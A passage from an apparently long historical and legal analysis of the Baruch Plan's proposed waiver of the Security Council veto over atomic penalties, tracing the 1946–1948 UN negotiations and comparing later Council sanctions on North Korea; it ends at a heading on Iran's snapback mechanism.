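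The press took up this complaint towards the end of the year. Time's *Atomic Age: The Inflexibles* (1946) called the American blueprint sound and sensible, but blamed Baruch for treating the slightest suggestion of change as sacrilege. It said his inflexibility gave the Russians "some slight ground" for their complaints of atomic blackmail, and that his constant talk of punishments did nothing to improve the atmosphere. It considered "punishment" an undiplomatic word and also an unrealistic one, since a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too, whatever it had signed.

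Acheson thought the clauses did harm largely by wasting attention. He had tried to hint in a recent speech that nobody solves a difficult problem by turning to an insoluble one, and he told Ross that Baruch had done this by emphasising enforcement. The difficult problem was how to control mines and plants, which Acheson thought patient work might still solve. He suggested that a committee spend thirty or ninety days studying what would follow from national control, international control or no control at each of the three steps. The study would start from the report that the commission's scientists had just completed. It would give governments a scientific basis for judging whether the two sides could be reconciled, which arguments about penalties and the veto could not provide.

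Acheson also reported that Swope, one of Baruch's own people, was sick of the sanctions and the veto and wanted to get away from both. He said the staff were looking for a way out by reading Article 51 as an obligation of self-defence and not only a right. Acheson guessed that this was Eberstadt's idea, and he didn't think much of it. His account is second-hand and comes from an opponent, so it doesn't prove that Baruch's team had changed its mind. A duty of self-defence needs no vote in the Council, so it would have made the fight over the veto unnecessary. It would also have left enforcement to the governments willing to fight for the treaty, and Acheson thought enforcement depended on them anyway.

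The evidence mostly suggests that the clauses did not prevent a treaty. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, Stalin and Molotov watched the Soviet position at the United Nations closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Acheson's own assistant, Herbert Marks, argued strongly in the November conversation that the Soviet government was unwilling to consider international control with adequate safeguards, and he supported Baruch's wish to force a vote. In April, Oppenheimer had thought that the consultants' plan was incompatible with the Soviet system, even though it then had no punishments in it.

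Even a critic of Baruch did not blame the clauses for the Soviet rejection of his plan. In 1964 The New York Review of Books published a review of Lilienthal's journals by a man who had recommended Lilienthal to the White House as chairman of the American atomic agency. The reviewer described the Acheson–Lilienthal report as a step into the light and accused Baruch of doing his best to defeat it, but he called the Soviet rebuff inevitable.

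If Moscow was going to refuse anyway, the clauses did less harm, but they still gave the Soviets a respectable reason to refuse. The Soviets could oppose a change in the voting rules by pointing to the Charter, which everyone had signed a year earlier and the United States had helped write. If they had had to object to foreign managers in their mines instead, they would have had to explain what they were hiding. This was a real loss for anyone who wanted the negotiations at least to show where the obstacle lay.

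The two objections, that the clauses were empty and that they were provocative, also cannot both be fully right. If the vote would change nothing, as Acheson argued, Moscow would lose nothing by giving up its veto, and its resistance is odd. Pride may explain some of that resistance, since the clause was plainly aimed at the Soviet Union. But a Soviet planner could also have feared that a Council majority would declare the Soviet Union a criminal, make an attack on it lawful and oblige wavering governments to join in. If that fear was reasonable, the clauses had some force, which supports the charge that they were provocative and weakens the charge that they were empty.

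### Fear, law and the year of warning

Baruch replied to Lilienthal that it would be dishonest to tell the public that a warning was security. In June he told the UN commission that it had to provide "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and that without penalties peace would be no more than "a feverish interlude between wars".

Acheson used almost the same argument against Baruch when he warned against kidding the American people. Baruch thought the public would take false comfort from a warning, and Acheson thought they would take it from a penalty. Both had a point, because a warning does not stop a violator, and a penalty clause can do so only if somebody is ready to enforce it. An honest account of the scheme would have told people that it might give them a year's notice, and that they might then have to fight. Baruch came close to saying this when he insisted that punishment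 could not be avoided as a subject, but he moved away from it when he spoke of a guarantee of safety.

Admiral William Leahy, the president's senior military adviser, made the argument from deterrence most plainly. On 24 May Baruch had asked seven commanders for suggestions about atomic control and how to outlaw war itself. In his reply, *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief* (1946), Leahy proposed that the United Nations outlaw the use of atomic bombs in war, except that a majority of the Security Council could authorise their use in retaliation against a country that had used them unlawfully.

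Leahy saw that this meant repealing the veto "on this one particular problem", and he expected difficulty. But he believed that even the most aggressive nations would hesitate if retaliation in kind were practically certain. He thought only the fear of punishment had much chance of making people want to comply, and that the punishment had to be "automatic and certain".

A government that holds a veto knows that the Council will never order penalties against it. Under a waiver it could no longer be sure, and when the penalty is an atomic attack, even a modest risk might be enough to deter, which is a fair answer to the objection that a doubtful punishment is useless. Acheson, however, would have said that the risk of war already existed. In his view, the waiver would add to that risk only if governments would do more with the Council's approval than without it, and he thought they would do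 almost nothing more against the Soviet Union.

Leahy's scheme is also inconsistent. Its punishment was meant to be automatic but depended on a majority vote, which might fail. Read literally, his rule would have required the United States to win a vote before it answered an atomic attack on its own cities, unless Article 51 allowed it to reply at once. The scheme also called for retaliation in kind, but no nation would own atomic bombs in the finished Acheson–Lilienthal system, and Leahy did not explain who would keep some for the purpose. He opposed any limit on American production until the peace treaties with the former enemies were ratified and inspection had proved itself in tests. In effect, he described a deterrent of American bombs, used with United Nations approval. This supports Baruch's veto waiver better than it supports the plan to which Baruch had attached it.

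The waiver he asked for was also much narrower than Baruch's, covering only the use of atomic bombs. Baruch wanted penalties for seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority, long before anyone had a bomb to use. Leahy's reasoning does not easily apply to those offences, because a threat of atomic retaliation for turning away an inspector is hard to believe.

Thomas Finletter, a lawyer and former State Department official who joined Urey on the radio, hoped for more. Urey listed three alternatives: do nothing, attack at once while other countries had no bombs, or secure adequate international control. He expected the first to end in an atomic war, and Finletter added that the new weapons favoured the aggressor. Finletter granted that Baruch's proposals were not specific on every point, but he thought their spirit was to eliminate war under the rule of law, which he regarded as another name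 for a limited world government.

That answers Acheson's objection directly. No institution in 1946 could act as a marshal, but people can build new institutions. Baruch, however, proposed neither an international army nor a court, only a promise not to veto punishment. A body able to coerce the Soviet Union would have needed stronger forces than the Soviet Union had, and the American government had shown in 1945 that it would not put its troops under anyone else's command.

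A more modest argument for the waiver is stronger than any of these. The consultants' warning was useful only if other governments could act on it before the violator had a weapon. Article 51 recognises self-defence after an armed attack, and soldiers who expel international staff from a reactor in their own country have not obviously attacked another country. So governments that wanted to use force during the year of warning would have needed the Council's authority, which a permanent member could have vetoed. With a waiver, the Council could have authorised force in time. Without one, governments might still have acted without authority, as they sometimes do, but some would have hesitated until the year had run out.

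### Where a waiver changes the outcome

Contemporaries tended to see the waiver as a way to punish great powers. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* (1946), reporting on Baruch's speech, described the veto as preventing the punishment of any "Big Five" member unless all five agreed. Acheson argued about the punishment of great powers too. But a treaty would also have to deal with weak states and the friends of powerful ones, and the veto works differently for each.

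| Violator | Veto kept | Veto waived | What the waiver changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak state on its own | The Council can order sanctions or force, since no permanent member objects | The Council can do the same | Little or nothing |
| A state that a permanent member protects | The protector blocks the Council, and other governments act separately or not at all | The Council can order penalties that bind the protector too | Possibly the outcome, if the protector would vote for its friend but not fight for it |
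| A permanent member | The accused blocks the Council, and other governments choose between war and giving way | The Council can order penalties, but other governments face the same choice | The legality of a response and perhaps the number of countries that join it |

If no permanent member wants to protect a weak state, none will veto action against it, and the ordinary rules are enough. At most, waiving the veto prevents a permanent member from holding up the decision while it bargains for something else.

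The voting rule can matter most when a great power wants to protect a friend that has broken the agreement, because a single veto is a very easy way to block punishment. Under a waiver, the protector would have to do something harder, such as sending the violator forbidden goods or soldiers. It would also be breaking the law itself, since UN members have promised to carry out the Council's decisions. Plenty of governments would veto a punishment to help an ally but abandon it if helping meant going that far.

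Waiving the veto would not have made it safe to punish every smaller country. If the Soviet Union had been ready to go to war for Poland, a waiver would have removed its vote but not its army, and punishing Poland would have been as dangerous as punishing the Soviet Union itself. Acheson assumed in advance that all of Eastern Europe would be on the Soviet side, and for those countries he was probably right that the voting rule mattered little. The waiver would have been more useful against a country with looser ties to its protector, and it would have applied to Washington's friends as well as Moscow's.

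Acheson's argument holds up well when the violator is a permanent member. A Council vote can't change the number of Soviet divisions, but it can change how other governments behave, so his confidence about the blocs matters. He placed India on the Soviet side, but after independence in 1947 it declined to join either bloc. He said "probably" of both Latin America and China, which in November 1946 still had a Nationalist government with American support. Governments in that position might well find it easier to cut off trade with a violator on the Council's orders than at Washington's request. A larger coalition would not have made a war with the Soviet Union safe or short, but it might have made war less attractive to Moscow.

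However, the clauses were a doubtful way to build a coalition in 1946. Acheson told Ross he had definite information that the British did not agree with Baruch's position, and he doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on. Benjamin Cohen, the State Department's counselor, thought that even governments that agreed with Baruch might not want to vote against the Russians on so important an issue. Time reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, none of them friendly to Moscow, were unhappy with American inflexibility. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, took the commission's eventual ten-to-nothing vote as a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. But a government risks little by approving a report. If Cohen was right that friendly governments were nervous about outvoting the Soviet Union over a report, they would have been far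 more nervous about voting to punish it.

Baruch could have proposed a narrower waiver, under which the permanent members kept the veto over penalties against themselves and gave it up only when another state was accused. That would have preserved most of the waiver's practical value and removed the prospect of a Council majority authorising war on Moscow. But it would also have openly exempted five governments from the treaty's penalties. The Charter already gave them much the same privilege, but Baruch's language of law and crime made an open exemption hard to accept. The Soviet Union might still have refused, because it would have lost the power to protect other states with its veto, and its neighbours in Eastern Europe would have been the first affected.

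## The clauses at the United Nations, 1946 to 1948

The UN Atomic Energy Commission had twelve members, the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada. It decided by majority, and no member had a veto. But it could only make recommendations, and a treaty that the Soviet Union refused to sign would have been useless. Baruch's clauses therefore needed the consent of Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, and of his superiors in Moscow.

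On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko proposed a rival convention that would ban atomic weapons immediately. Governments would have three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws that severely punished violations. Edward Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, reports that Gromyko wanted the state where a breach occurred to punish it. A government that secretly built a bomb would therefore have had to prosecute itself. According to minutes in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the Dutch representative, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that any international sanction would still need the votes of all five permanent members, which he thought a remote possibility.

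### The American memorandum of July 1946

In early July a small sub-committee met almost daily under Evatt, the Australian minister. A 5 July cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported that the talks had narrowed to the control measures and the Authority's relationship with the UN, particularly the Security Council. Baruch's speech had left that relationship vague, and Evatt and the Americans each wrote a paper on it.

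Evatt wanted to keep the atomic treaty separate from the Security Council. The treaty would have its own penalties and an impartial international court, and nobody would have a veto inside the Authority. The Council would still deal with aggression under the Charter's existing rules, whatever weapon the aggressor used. The Authority could report a serious breach to the Council, and Evatt thought a breach might be grave enough to justify self-defence under Article 51.

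The Americans wanted the Council itself to punish serious offenders, without a veto. They set out their case in the third of a series of memoranda, which Shils attributes to Eberstadt. It started from the fact that the Charter's drafters had not considered atomic energy. No existing UN body could own plants, manage them, inspect them and license them, so a new treaty would have to create the Authority and define its relations with the Council. The Americans then divided the Authority's business into three classes:

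1. **Administrative matters.** The Authority would have the last word.
2. **Breaches too small to threaten the peace.** A review board might hear these. The Council would enforce the outcome by a procedural vote, to which no veto applies.
3. **Serious offences.** The treaty would list these, and the Council would deal with them as threats to the peace. The Americans offered Baruch's five violations as examples.

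They justified the procedural vote by arguing that a government defying the Authority's proper orders creates a situation the Council must address, however small the original offence.

For serious offences, the Americans had to explain how the Council could act without a veto when the Charter required the permanent members to concur. They argued that no state had to join the treaty, but a state that joined would have agreed beforehand to the offences and their punishment, and could not fairly withdraw that agreement when the Council came to vote. They also wrote that the veto was meant to protect nations and was "not a shield" for criminal acts. Since the permanent members would in effect have been unanimous when they signed, the Americans claimed that the waiver did not impair the doctrine of unanimity, and they proposed no amendment to the Charter.

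They also suggested a response that needed no vote. Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". According to Wu, the Americans thought an atomic attack would obviously justify a response under the article, and suggested that the treaty might widen "armed attack" to include certain preliminary steps. Other governments could then have claimed the right to bomb a seized reactor before it produced a weapon, which Article 51 alone did not clearly allow.

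Under the memorandum, a permanent member that signed the treaty would have given up its veto over the punishment of every serious atomic offence. In Britain, The Spectator's *The Atom and the Veto* (19 July 1946) described the memorandum as offering the Russians a chance to cooperate "without abandoning the veto". This was true only in that the Charter's text would stay the same.

### Gromyko's reply

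Gromyko read the American proposal correctly. On 24 July he told the commission's control committee that the Charter already gave the Security Council full power over atomic energy, because it covers every threat to peace and names no particular weapon. He noticed that the Authority would decide which class a case belonged to, and therefore which cases reached the Council, and he concluded that it would be almost independent of the Council. He also thought the Americans were using an agreement outside the Charter to change the meaning of Article 51 entirely. He thought they were doing the same to the Charter's protection of domestic affairs, since they wanted the treaty to declare atomic energy an international matter.

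He mistakenly thought the Americans wanted a procedural vote on serious offences, but they had proposed one only for lesser breaches. The practical effect was much the same, since under the American scheme no permanent member could lawfully block action against either kind of violation.

Gromyko's main objection was that it would be "wrong, perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members, because they would provide most of the means for stopping an aggressor. The United States and the other sponsoring governments had told the smaller states almost the same thing at San Francisco a year earlier. The argument is good when a great power merely dislikes a proposed action, since its forces may be needed and it will not send them unwillingly. It is much weaker when that power is the accused, because nobody would be counting on the violator's troops. Gromyko made no exception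 for an accused power. He said the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals in their present form, either as a whole or in their separate parts.

### Testing the two legal positions

The American argument from consent is sound but limited. The Charter allows each permanent member to block a decision but does not require it to, and a state can promise not to use a right. A permanent member could have kept that promise by abstaining. Two days after Gromyko's speech, van Kleffens pointed out that every state that signs a treaty limits its own freedom without losing its sovereignty.

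A permanent member could break its promise not to use the veto. Article 27 would still require its concurrence, since a separate treaty could not change how the Council counts votes. Its "no" vote would breach the treaty but still defeat the resolution. A permanent member that had already violated the atomic treaty would hardly hesitate to break another clause of it. The promise would put more pressure on a permanent member that wanted to protect a violator, because it would have to break the treaty itself to do so.

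An amendment to the Charter would have removed this weakness, because the Council could then have ignored the vote. But two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members, must ratify an amendment. The Americans had chosen the quicker route and accepted a weaker guarantee, though they did not present it that way.

Evatt also raised the problem that, under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. This probably does not defeat the waiver, since casting a veto is not an obligation. Evatt himself could hardly imagine a well-drafted atomic treaty conflicting with the Charter.

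The proposal on lesser breaches was much weaker. Enforcing an order against an unwilling government is very different from a procedural matter such as setting an agenda, and the United States had helped to claim a wide veto in 1945. A permanent member could also have used the double veto. The five permanent members could have promised in the treaty to treat such enforcement as procedural, but that would in effect have been a second waiver of the veto. This would rarely have mattered, because the American list of serious offences covered, in Wu's words, "virtually every possible breach" of the controls.

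Gromyko's strongest legal argument concerned Article 51. The parties to a treaty can agree on what they will regard as an attack, but the article refers to an attack that "occurs", and preparing an attack is not the same as carrying one out. Under the wider definition, any government could have declared that a neighbour's preparations amounted to an attack and then bombed it. To prevent that, the treaty would have had to name someone to judge the preparations. If the Council judged them, a permanent member could veto the decision unless the waiver covered that vote as well. If the Authority judged them by majority, a body designed to run reactors would be deciding when governments could go to war.

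Evatt's scheme avoided most of these problems for penalties short of force. Governments do not need the Council's permission to stop trading with a violator or to cut off its supply of atomic fuel, so a treaty could have allowed those penalties to be imposed by majority vote. The use of force would still have required either the Council's approval or a prior armed attack.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission's lawyers never gave an opinion on any of this. Their committee met three times, drew up a list of topics and asked which to take first. On 9 August the delegates agreed that the committee should not start until they told it to. In its December report, the commission still listed the control agency's relations with UN organs among the questions it had yet to study. By then it had voted to ban the veto over punishment without deciding how a ban would work in law.

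### Majority voting "in appropriate cases"

According to Shils, the French, Dutch and Australian delegates expected trouble over the veto and tried to steer the talks towards technical questions. The control committee suspended its meetings in August to wait for a scientific report, and resumed in October. Late that month Gromyko still maintained that national control of atomic energy was sufficient. Then, on 28 October, Stalin told an American interviewer that "a strong international control" was needed.

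Soviet cables in the University of Maryland collection partly show how this change came about. On 27 October Molotov told Stalin that he planned to speak at the United Nations about veto powers, atomic bombs and arms reduction. On 7 November, after seeing the American reaction to the Soviet proposal, he suggested adding an institution for international control, created through the Security Council. Moscow was moving towards international control, but it wanted the controlling body tied to the Security Council, the only place where it had a veto.

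In the General Assembly's debates that autumn, Molotov accepted that no government should have a veto over the daily work of inspection and control. Gromyko repeated the concession in the commission on 30 December. He called it "indisputable" that the control bodies should work under their own rules, and said those rules should allow decisions "by majority in appropriate cases" (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune).

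This was a useful concession, because no great power could have stopped an inspection merely by voting against it. But Gromyko did not define the appropriate cases or, more importantly, make clear whether the control body could find by majority vote that a state had broken the treaty. Baruch had left the same question open in June. If Moscow had accepted majority findings, a violator could still have escaped Council penalties, but only after an international body had publicly declared it guilty. Gromyko conceded nothing on the penalties themselves, and in the same speech he asked the commission to delete the veto clause from its report.

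Wu blames Baruch for failing to explore this offer. She follows Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official who, in his history of the postwar arms talks, cites the offer as a Soviet amendment of 1947. The date is a problem for this criticism, because Truman had accepted Baruch's resignation on 4 January 1947. Bechhoefer was probably thinking of one of the twelve amendments that Gromyko submitted on 18 February.

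The criticism is still partly fair. Gromyko used almost the same words on 30 December, with Baruch in the room, and Molotov had accepted the principle weeks earlier. Baruch responded by tersely moving to adopt the report. But it was his successors who failed to ask in 1947 what "appropriate cases" meant.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

Baruch had begun pressing for a decision on 5 December, when he presented findings and recommendations to the commission. The commission's membership was due to change at the end of the year, as new states joined the Security Council, and it had already resolved to report by 31 December. Shils adds that the Americans feared the Soviet disarmament campaign would extend to their stock of atomic bombs before any system of control existed.

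Several friendly governments supported the plan but disliked Baruch's inflexibility on the veto. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada warned that military sanctions against a great power would mean war, whether that power resisted by force or by casting a veto. He asked for care in the wording. The Chinese delegate, Quo, promised to support the American resolutions if they came to a vote, but thought a unanimous decision might be desirable.

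Baruch tried to address these worries by separating offences that governments could foresee and define from those they could not. Governments could agree beforehand on punishments for the first kind, and no veto should apply. The Council would deal with the rest under its usual rules. This was a more modest version of the July argument from consent, and it gave the permanent members a real safeguard, since they could refuse to put an offence on the list. The French and Canadian delegates were not impressed by the distinction.

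Other delegations looked for wording that would achieve the same thing without the word "veto", but only partly succeeded. The draft ruled out any legal right, "by veto or otherwise", that would protect a "wilful violator" from the consequences of breaking the treaty. This was milder than Baruch's June speech, because it did not cover accidental breaches and took effect only once the treaty had defined the crimes and fixed the punishments. A separate Mexican amendment barred any veto over the work of the Authority, including inspection. The drafting committee could not agree on either passage, recorded a particular disagreement over "by veto or otherwise", and left the decision to the full commission.

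The commission met on 30 December. Gromyko had taken no part in the debate since 17 December, when he asked for more time to study the proposals. He now said that the clause contradicted the Charter, and that he objected to its substance, not just its wording. He also complained that the report placed control "within the framework of the United Nations", although the Assembly had resolved earlier that month to place it within the framework of the Security Council. He called it "light-minded" to suggest, as Baruch had three days earlier, that only would-be violators wanted a veto.

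Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British representative, had hoped that different wording might win everyone's acceptance, but Gromyko's answer showed that the Soviet Union opposed the principle itself, so Cadogan supported the report as it stood. The Dutch suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much else the members agreed on, but then dropped the idea.

That afternoon the commission adopted the whole report, including the veto clause, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Polish delegate, Oscar Lange, recognised the "great work" in the report but thought some passages lacked the agreement of the five great powers, which Poland regarded as essential.

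The commission decided by majority, so Moscow could not have vetoed the Baruch Plan there in 1946, although writers sometimes state that it did. Gromyko abstained on the report. His abstention committed his government to nothing, and he could raise the same objections again in the Security Council.

### The Soviet veto of June 1948

The Council took up the report early in 1947 but did not decide on its substance. In March it sent the problem back to the commission, so the Soviet Union had no endorsement of the plan to veto. The commission produced a second report that September, and the Council again took no decisive action.

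In May 1948 the commission sent the Council a third report, admitting that it had reached a stalemate. The State Department (1948) telegraphed detailed instructions to the American delegation in June. It wanted the debate over before July, because Ukraine and then the Soviet Union would hold the Council's presidency over the summer. It also wanted to draw the world's attention to the Soviet refusal. The delegates were to propose that the Council approve the plan. If the Soviet Union vetoed this, a friendly member would propose simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. If the Soviets voted in favour, which the department thought unlikely, the delegates were to seek an adjournment and await new instructions.

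On 22 June the Council voted on the American resolution, which would have approved the recommendations of 1946, including the ban on using the veto to protect a violator. Nine members voted for it, more than enough to pass, but the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it, and the Soviet vote was a veto. Moscow therefore did veto an endorsement of the majority's plan, but eighteen months after the date writers usually give. The Council then adopted a Canadian resolution to send the reports to the Assembly, by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

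The telegram also bears on the American legal case of 1946. In July of that year, Eberstadt had assumed that the Council could enforce orders against a government by a procedural vote. Two years later, the Americans planned to treat the Canadian resolution as procedural, but Washington would not challenge the double veto if the Soviets used it to dispute this, even though the resolution would only forward some reports. The department told its delegates not to vote in a way that conflicted with the 1945 statement on which the double veto rested.

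The Soviet veto had little practical effect. The resolution would have made the plan an approved basis for a treaty, but the Council could not have forced the Soviet Union to sign one. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, endorsed the plan that November, but no treaty followed.

### Was the veto clause the real obstacle?

According to Wu, Bechhoefer thought the clause gave Moscow a chance to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". He meant that the argument over the veto concerned the political relationship between the great powers and had little to do with how to control atomic plants. He accepted that the waiver left the Charter's veto legally intact, but he thought the Soviets would see the waiver as an American decision to attack the continued unity of the great powers, the basis of the postwar settlement.

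The first weeks of the talks support him. Gromyko was ready to attack the veto waiver on 19 June. Shils infers that he was not yet ready to discuss international ownership, although the Acheson–Lilienthal report had been public since March. There was also some reason to hope for a bargain, because Gromyko had himself suggested a committee to work on control systems and on sanctions against the unlawful use of atomic energy. The Americans might have dropped the more offensive parts of the waiver if the Soviets had accepted the main elements of the control system.

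The Soviets soon gave other reasons for refusing. Gromyko's amendments of 18 February 1947 deleted the ban on the veto but accepted international management of existing plants. For about two weeks, agreement seemed closer. Then, on 5 March, Gromyko called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and described it as an attempt by American capitalists to dominate the Soviet economy. Shils assumes that new instructions had arrived from Moscow.

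The proposals that the Soviets finally submitted on 11 June 1947 relied on inspection, which the consultants had rejected as insufficient a year earlier. Inspectors would normally visit only plants that governments had declared. The control body would not impose penalties but could make recommendations on enforcement to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. The veto on sanctions was only one of the five main differences between the two sides that the commission's working committee listed that August. The others were the safeguards for strict control, the number of treaties, the order and timing of the stages, and atomic weapons research by the international agency.

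Before the vote of June 1948, Ukraine's representative, Dmitri Manuilsky, argued that it was absurd to supervise uranium mines without first banning the bomb, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *325th Meeting* (1948). He compared the Americans to Chicago butchers who, when told to stop slaughtering cattle, demand international control of the ore used to make their knives.

By March 1947 at the latest, Moscow was openly opposing the plan because it did not want foreigners running its atomic industry and did not want to wait for a control system before the Americans gave up their bombs. Bechhoefer would have called this the right reason. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland collection, which refers readers to an essay by the historian David Holloway, support this account. Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily want an agreement at all, and a draft directive to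 Soviet delegates in November 1948 described a quota system for atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons. Dropping the veto waiver would not have met the demand for a ban.

The Soviet Union objected to both the waiver and management partly because it expected to be in the minority in any international body. A hostile majority could punish it through the Council and decide through the Authority how its plants were run. Soviet speakers in the Assembly in 1948 complained that the United States would dominate the control agency through a reliable majority. Even without the veto clause, the Soviets would have had this reason to refuse.

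Shils, writing just after the commission stopped work in 1948, accepted that a concession might not have changed the Soviet position. He thought the United States should have made one anyway, because it would at least have shown whether an agreement was available. Like Acheson, he thought the veto waiver was worth little. He added that even without a veto, Council members could strike deals, and a violator could threaten or court the undecided.

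Shils offered several guesses about why the Americans held firm. Baruch was personally committed to the clause, and a Soviet surrender on the veto would have helped get a treaty through the Senate. In September 1946 Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, had publicly attacked Baruch and played down the veto question, so adopting Wallace's position would have been humiliating. As hope of agreement faded, the clause also became a way to discredit the Soviets with the Western public. Shils was working from public evidence, but the State Department's telegram of June 1948 bears out this last guess.

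The clause soured the first months of the talks, when the Soviet position was least settled, and kept the other delegations busy looking for acceptable wording. It probably did not prevent a treaty, because the Soviet Union went on to reject international management and refused to delay the ban on bombs until a system of control was in place. Nobody can be certain, because the Americans never offered to drop the clause in return for Soviet acceptance of the rest of the plan.

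## North Korea and Iran: UN sanctions with the veto kept and with the veto waived in advance

Baruch's waiver never came into force, so nobody can know how it would have worked. But the Security Council has since dealt with two states that broke nuclear obligations and hold no veto. With North Korea, it followed the Charter's ordinary rules, which let any permanent member veto sanctions. With Iran, the permanent members agreed in 2015 to a mechanism called snapback, under which none of them could veto the return of old sanctions. Both countries had friends among the permanent members, and a waiver ought to make the most difference for states with that protection.

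### From the inspectors to the Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that governments are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It owns no mines or reactors, unlike the Authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed, and mostly inspects plants that governments run and have declared. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept these inspections.

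Under the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of thirty-five governments. The board calls on the offender to put things right and reports the non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Baruch never said who would decide whether a violation had happened. Under the statute the board decides, by a vote that no government can veto, including the permanent members of the Council. The board can cut off the agency's own help, but it cannot order other sanctions. It can only send the case to the Council, where the veto applies.

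The board reported North Korea to the Council twice before anyone punished it. In 1992 inspectors found that its declared plutonium did not match their samples. It refused them access to two further sites and in March 1993 announced that it was leaving the treaty. The board reported it on 1 April. In May the Council asked it to reconsider, by thirteen votes to none with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no penalty. A bilateral deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants in 1994. When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty in January 2003. The board reported it again in February, and the Council took no action.

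North Korea first tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, nearly four years after the inspectors left. The consultants of 1946 had hoped for about one year of warning. No country vetoed a resolution on North Korea in those years. China, North Korea's ally and main trading partner, opposed sanctions, while the United States focused on Iraq and then on talks that China hosted. The possibility of a veto probably discouraged countries from proposing a resolution, but it was not the only reason for the delay.

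### Ten unanimous resolutions

After the test, the Council took five days to impose sanctions under Chapter VII. It adopted ten sanctions resolutions by the end of 2017, all of them unanimously. Two of these, in January 2013 and June 2017, mainly added names to the list of people and companies under sanctions. The other eight built up the restrictions:

| Resolution | Date | What prompted it | Main additions |
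|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Embargo on heavy arms and on nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes |
| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Wider arms embargo; cargo inspections; a panel of experts |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; first limits on coal and iron exports |
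| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | A fixed cap on coal exports |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Two long-range missile tests | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; first cap on refined fuel |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Another long-range missile test | Much lower fuel cap; North Korean workers abroad to go home |

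These were serious penalties. South Korea's trade promotion agency estimated that North Korean exports fell by about 86 per cent in 2018. So the Council can punish a protected state severely under the ordinary voting rule if its protectors are annoyed enough with it. But the sanctions did not stop the weapons programme. The Council imposed them one at a time, each after another test, and the most severe came more than ten years after the first explosion, when North Korea already had the weapons it wanted.

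Baruch would have wanted the penalties settled beforehand. Resolution 2397 came close in one paragraph, where the Security Council decided that it would further restrict oil supplies to North Korea if the country tested another nuclear device or intercontinental missile. China and Russia voted for the resolution. But the Council still had to pass another resolution to impose the penalty, and no permanent member had waived its veto over that one.

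North Korea resumed its intercontinental missile tests in 2022. On 26 May the United States proposed a resolution that would have cut the annual limit on crude oil from four million barrels to three million, and on refined fuel from 500,000 barrels to 375,000. Thirteen members voted for it. China and Russia had agreed in advance to penalize such tests, but they vetoed the resolution the first time the penalty applied, arguing that more sanctions would not help and would hurt ordinary people. No veto had stopped sanctions on North Korea before, and the vote is about the clearest test available of a penalty agreed in advance without a waiver of the veto.

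### The end of the North Korea panel

The next veto blocked the renewal of the panel of eight experts that the Council had created in 2009 to monitor the sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the panel analysed reports of evasion, advised on better enforcement and suggested names for the sanctions list. On 28 March 2024, thirteen Council members voted to renew it for another year, Russia voted against and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

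Russia's representative complained that the panel printed biased information and analysed newspaper headlines. He also argued that the sanctions no longer suited conditions on the peninsula. The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun in the previous year to report on Russia's own violations. By then several governments were accusing Russia of buying North Korean munitions and missiles for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

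Russia had first asked for a one-year limit on all the sanctions in return for renewing the panel. The sanctions would then have lapsed unless the Council voted to continue them. Russia needed such a bargain because the sanctions on North Korea have no end date. Only another Council decision can lift them, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that. The panel needed a new mandate every year, so Russia could end the monitoring by itself. A permanent member can therefore use its veto to end a measure that has to be renewed, but not one that continues by default.

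The panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024. That October, eleven governments, among them the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work outside the United Nations. It has published reports on North Korea's arms trade with Russia and on its cyber operations. Russia and China are not members, so the team can publish without their approval. But it lacks the standing of a UN body, and a government that dislikes its findings can dismiss them as the work of one side.

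Russia voted for every UN resolution imposing sanctions on North Korea, and in 2026 those sanctions still bind every UN member. The Council's committee on them still exists, but it has not had an agreed chair this year because the dispute over Iran has held up the appointment of chairs for all such committees. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that the Council had not yet chosen its committee leaders. In September, Britain was still accusing Russia of helping both North Korea and Iran evade sanctions.

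### How snapback works

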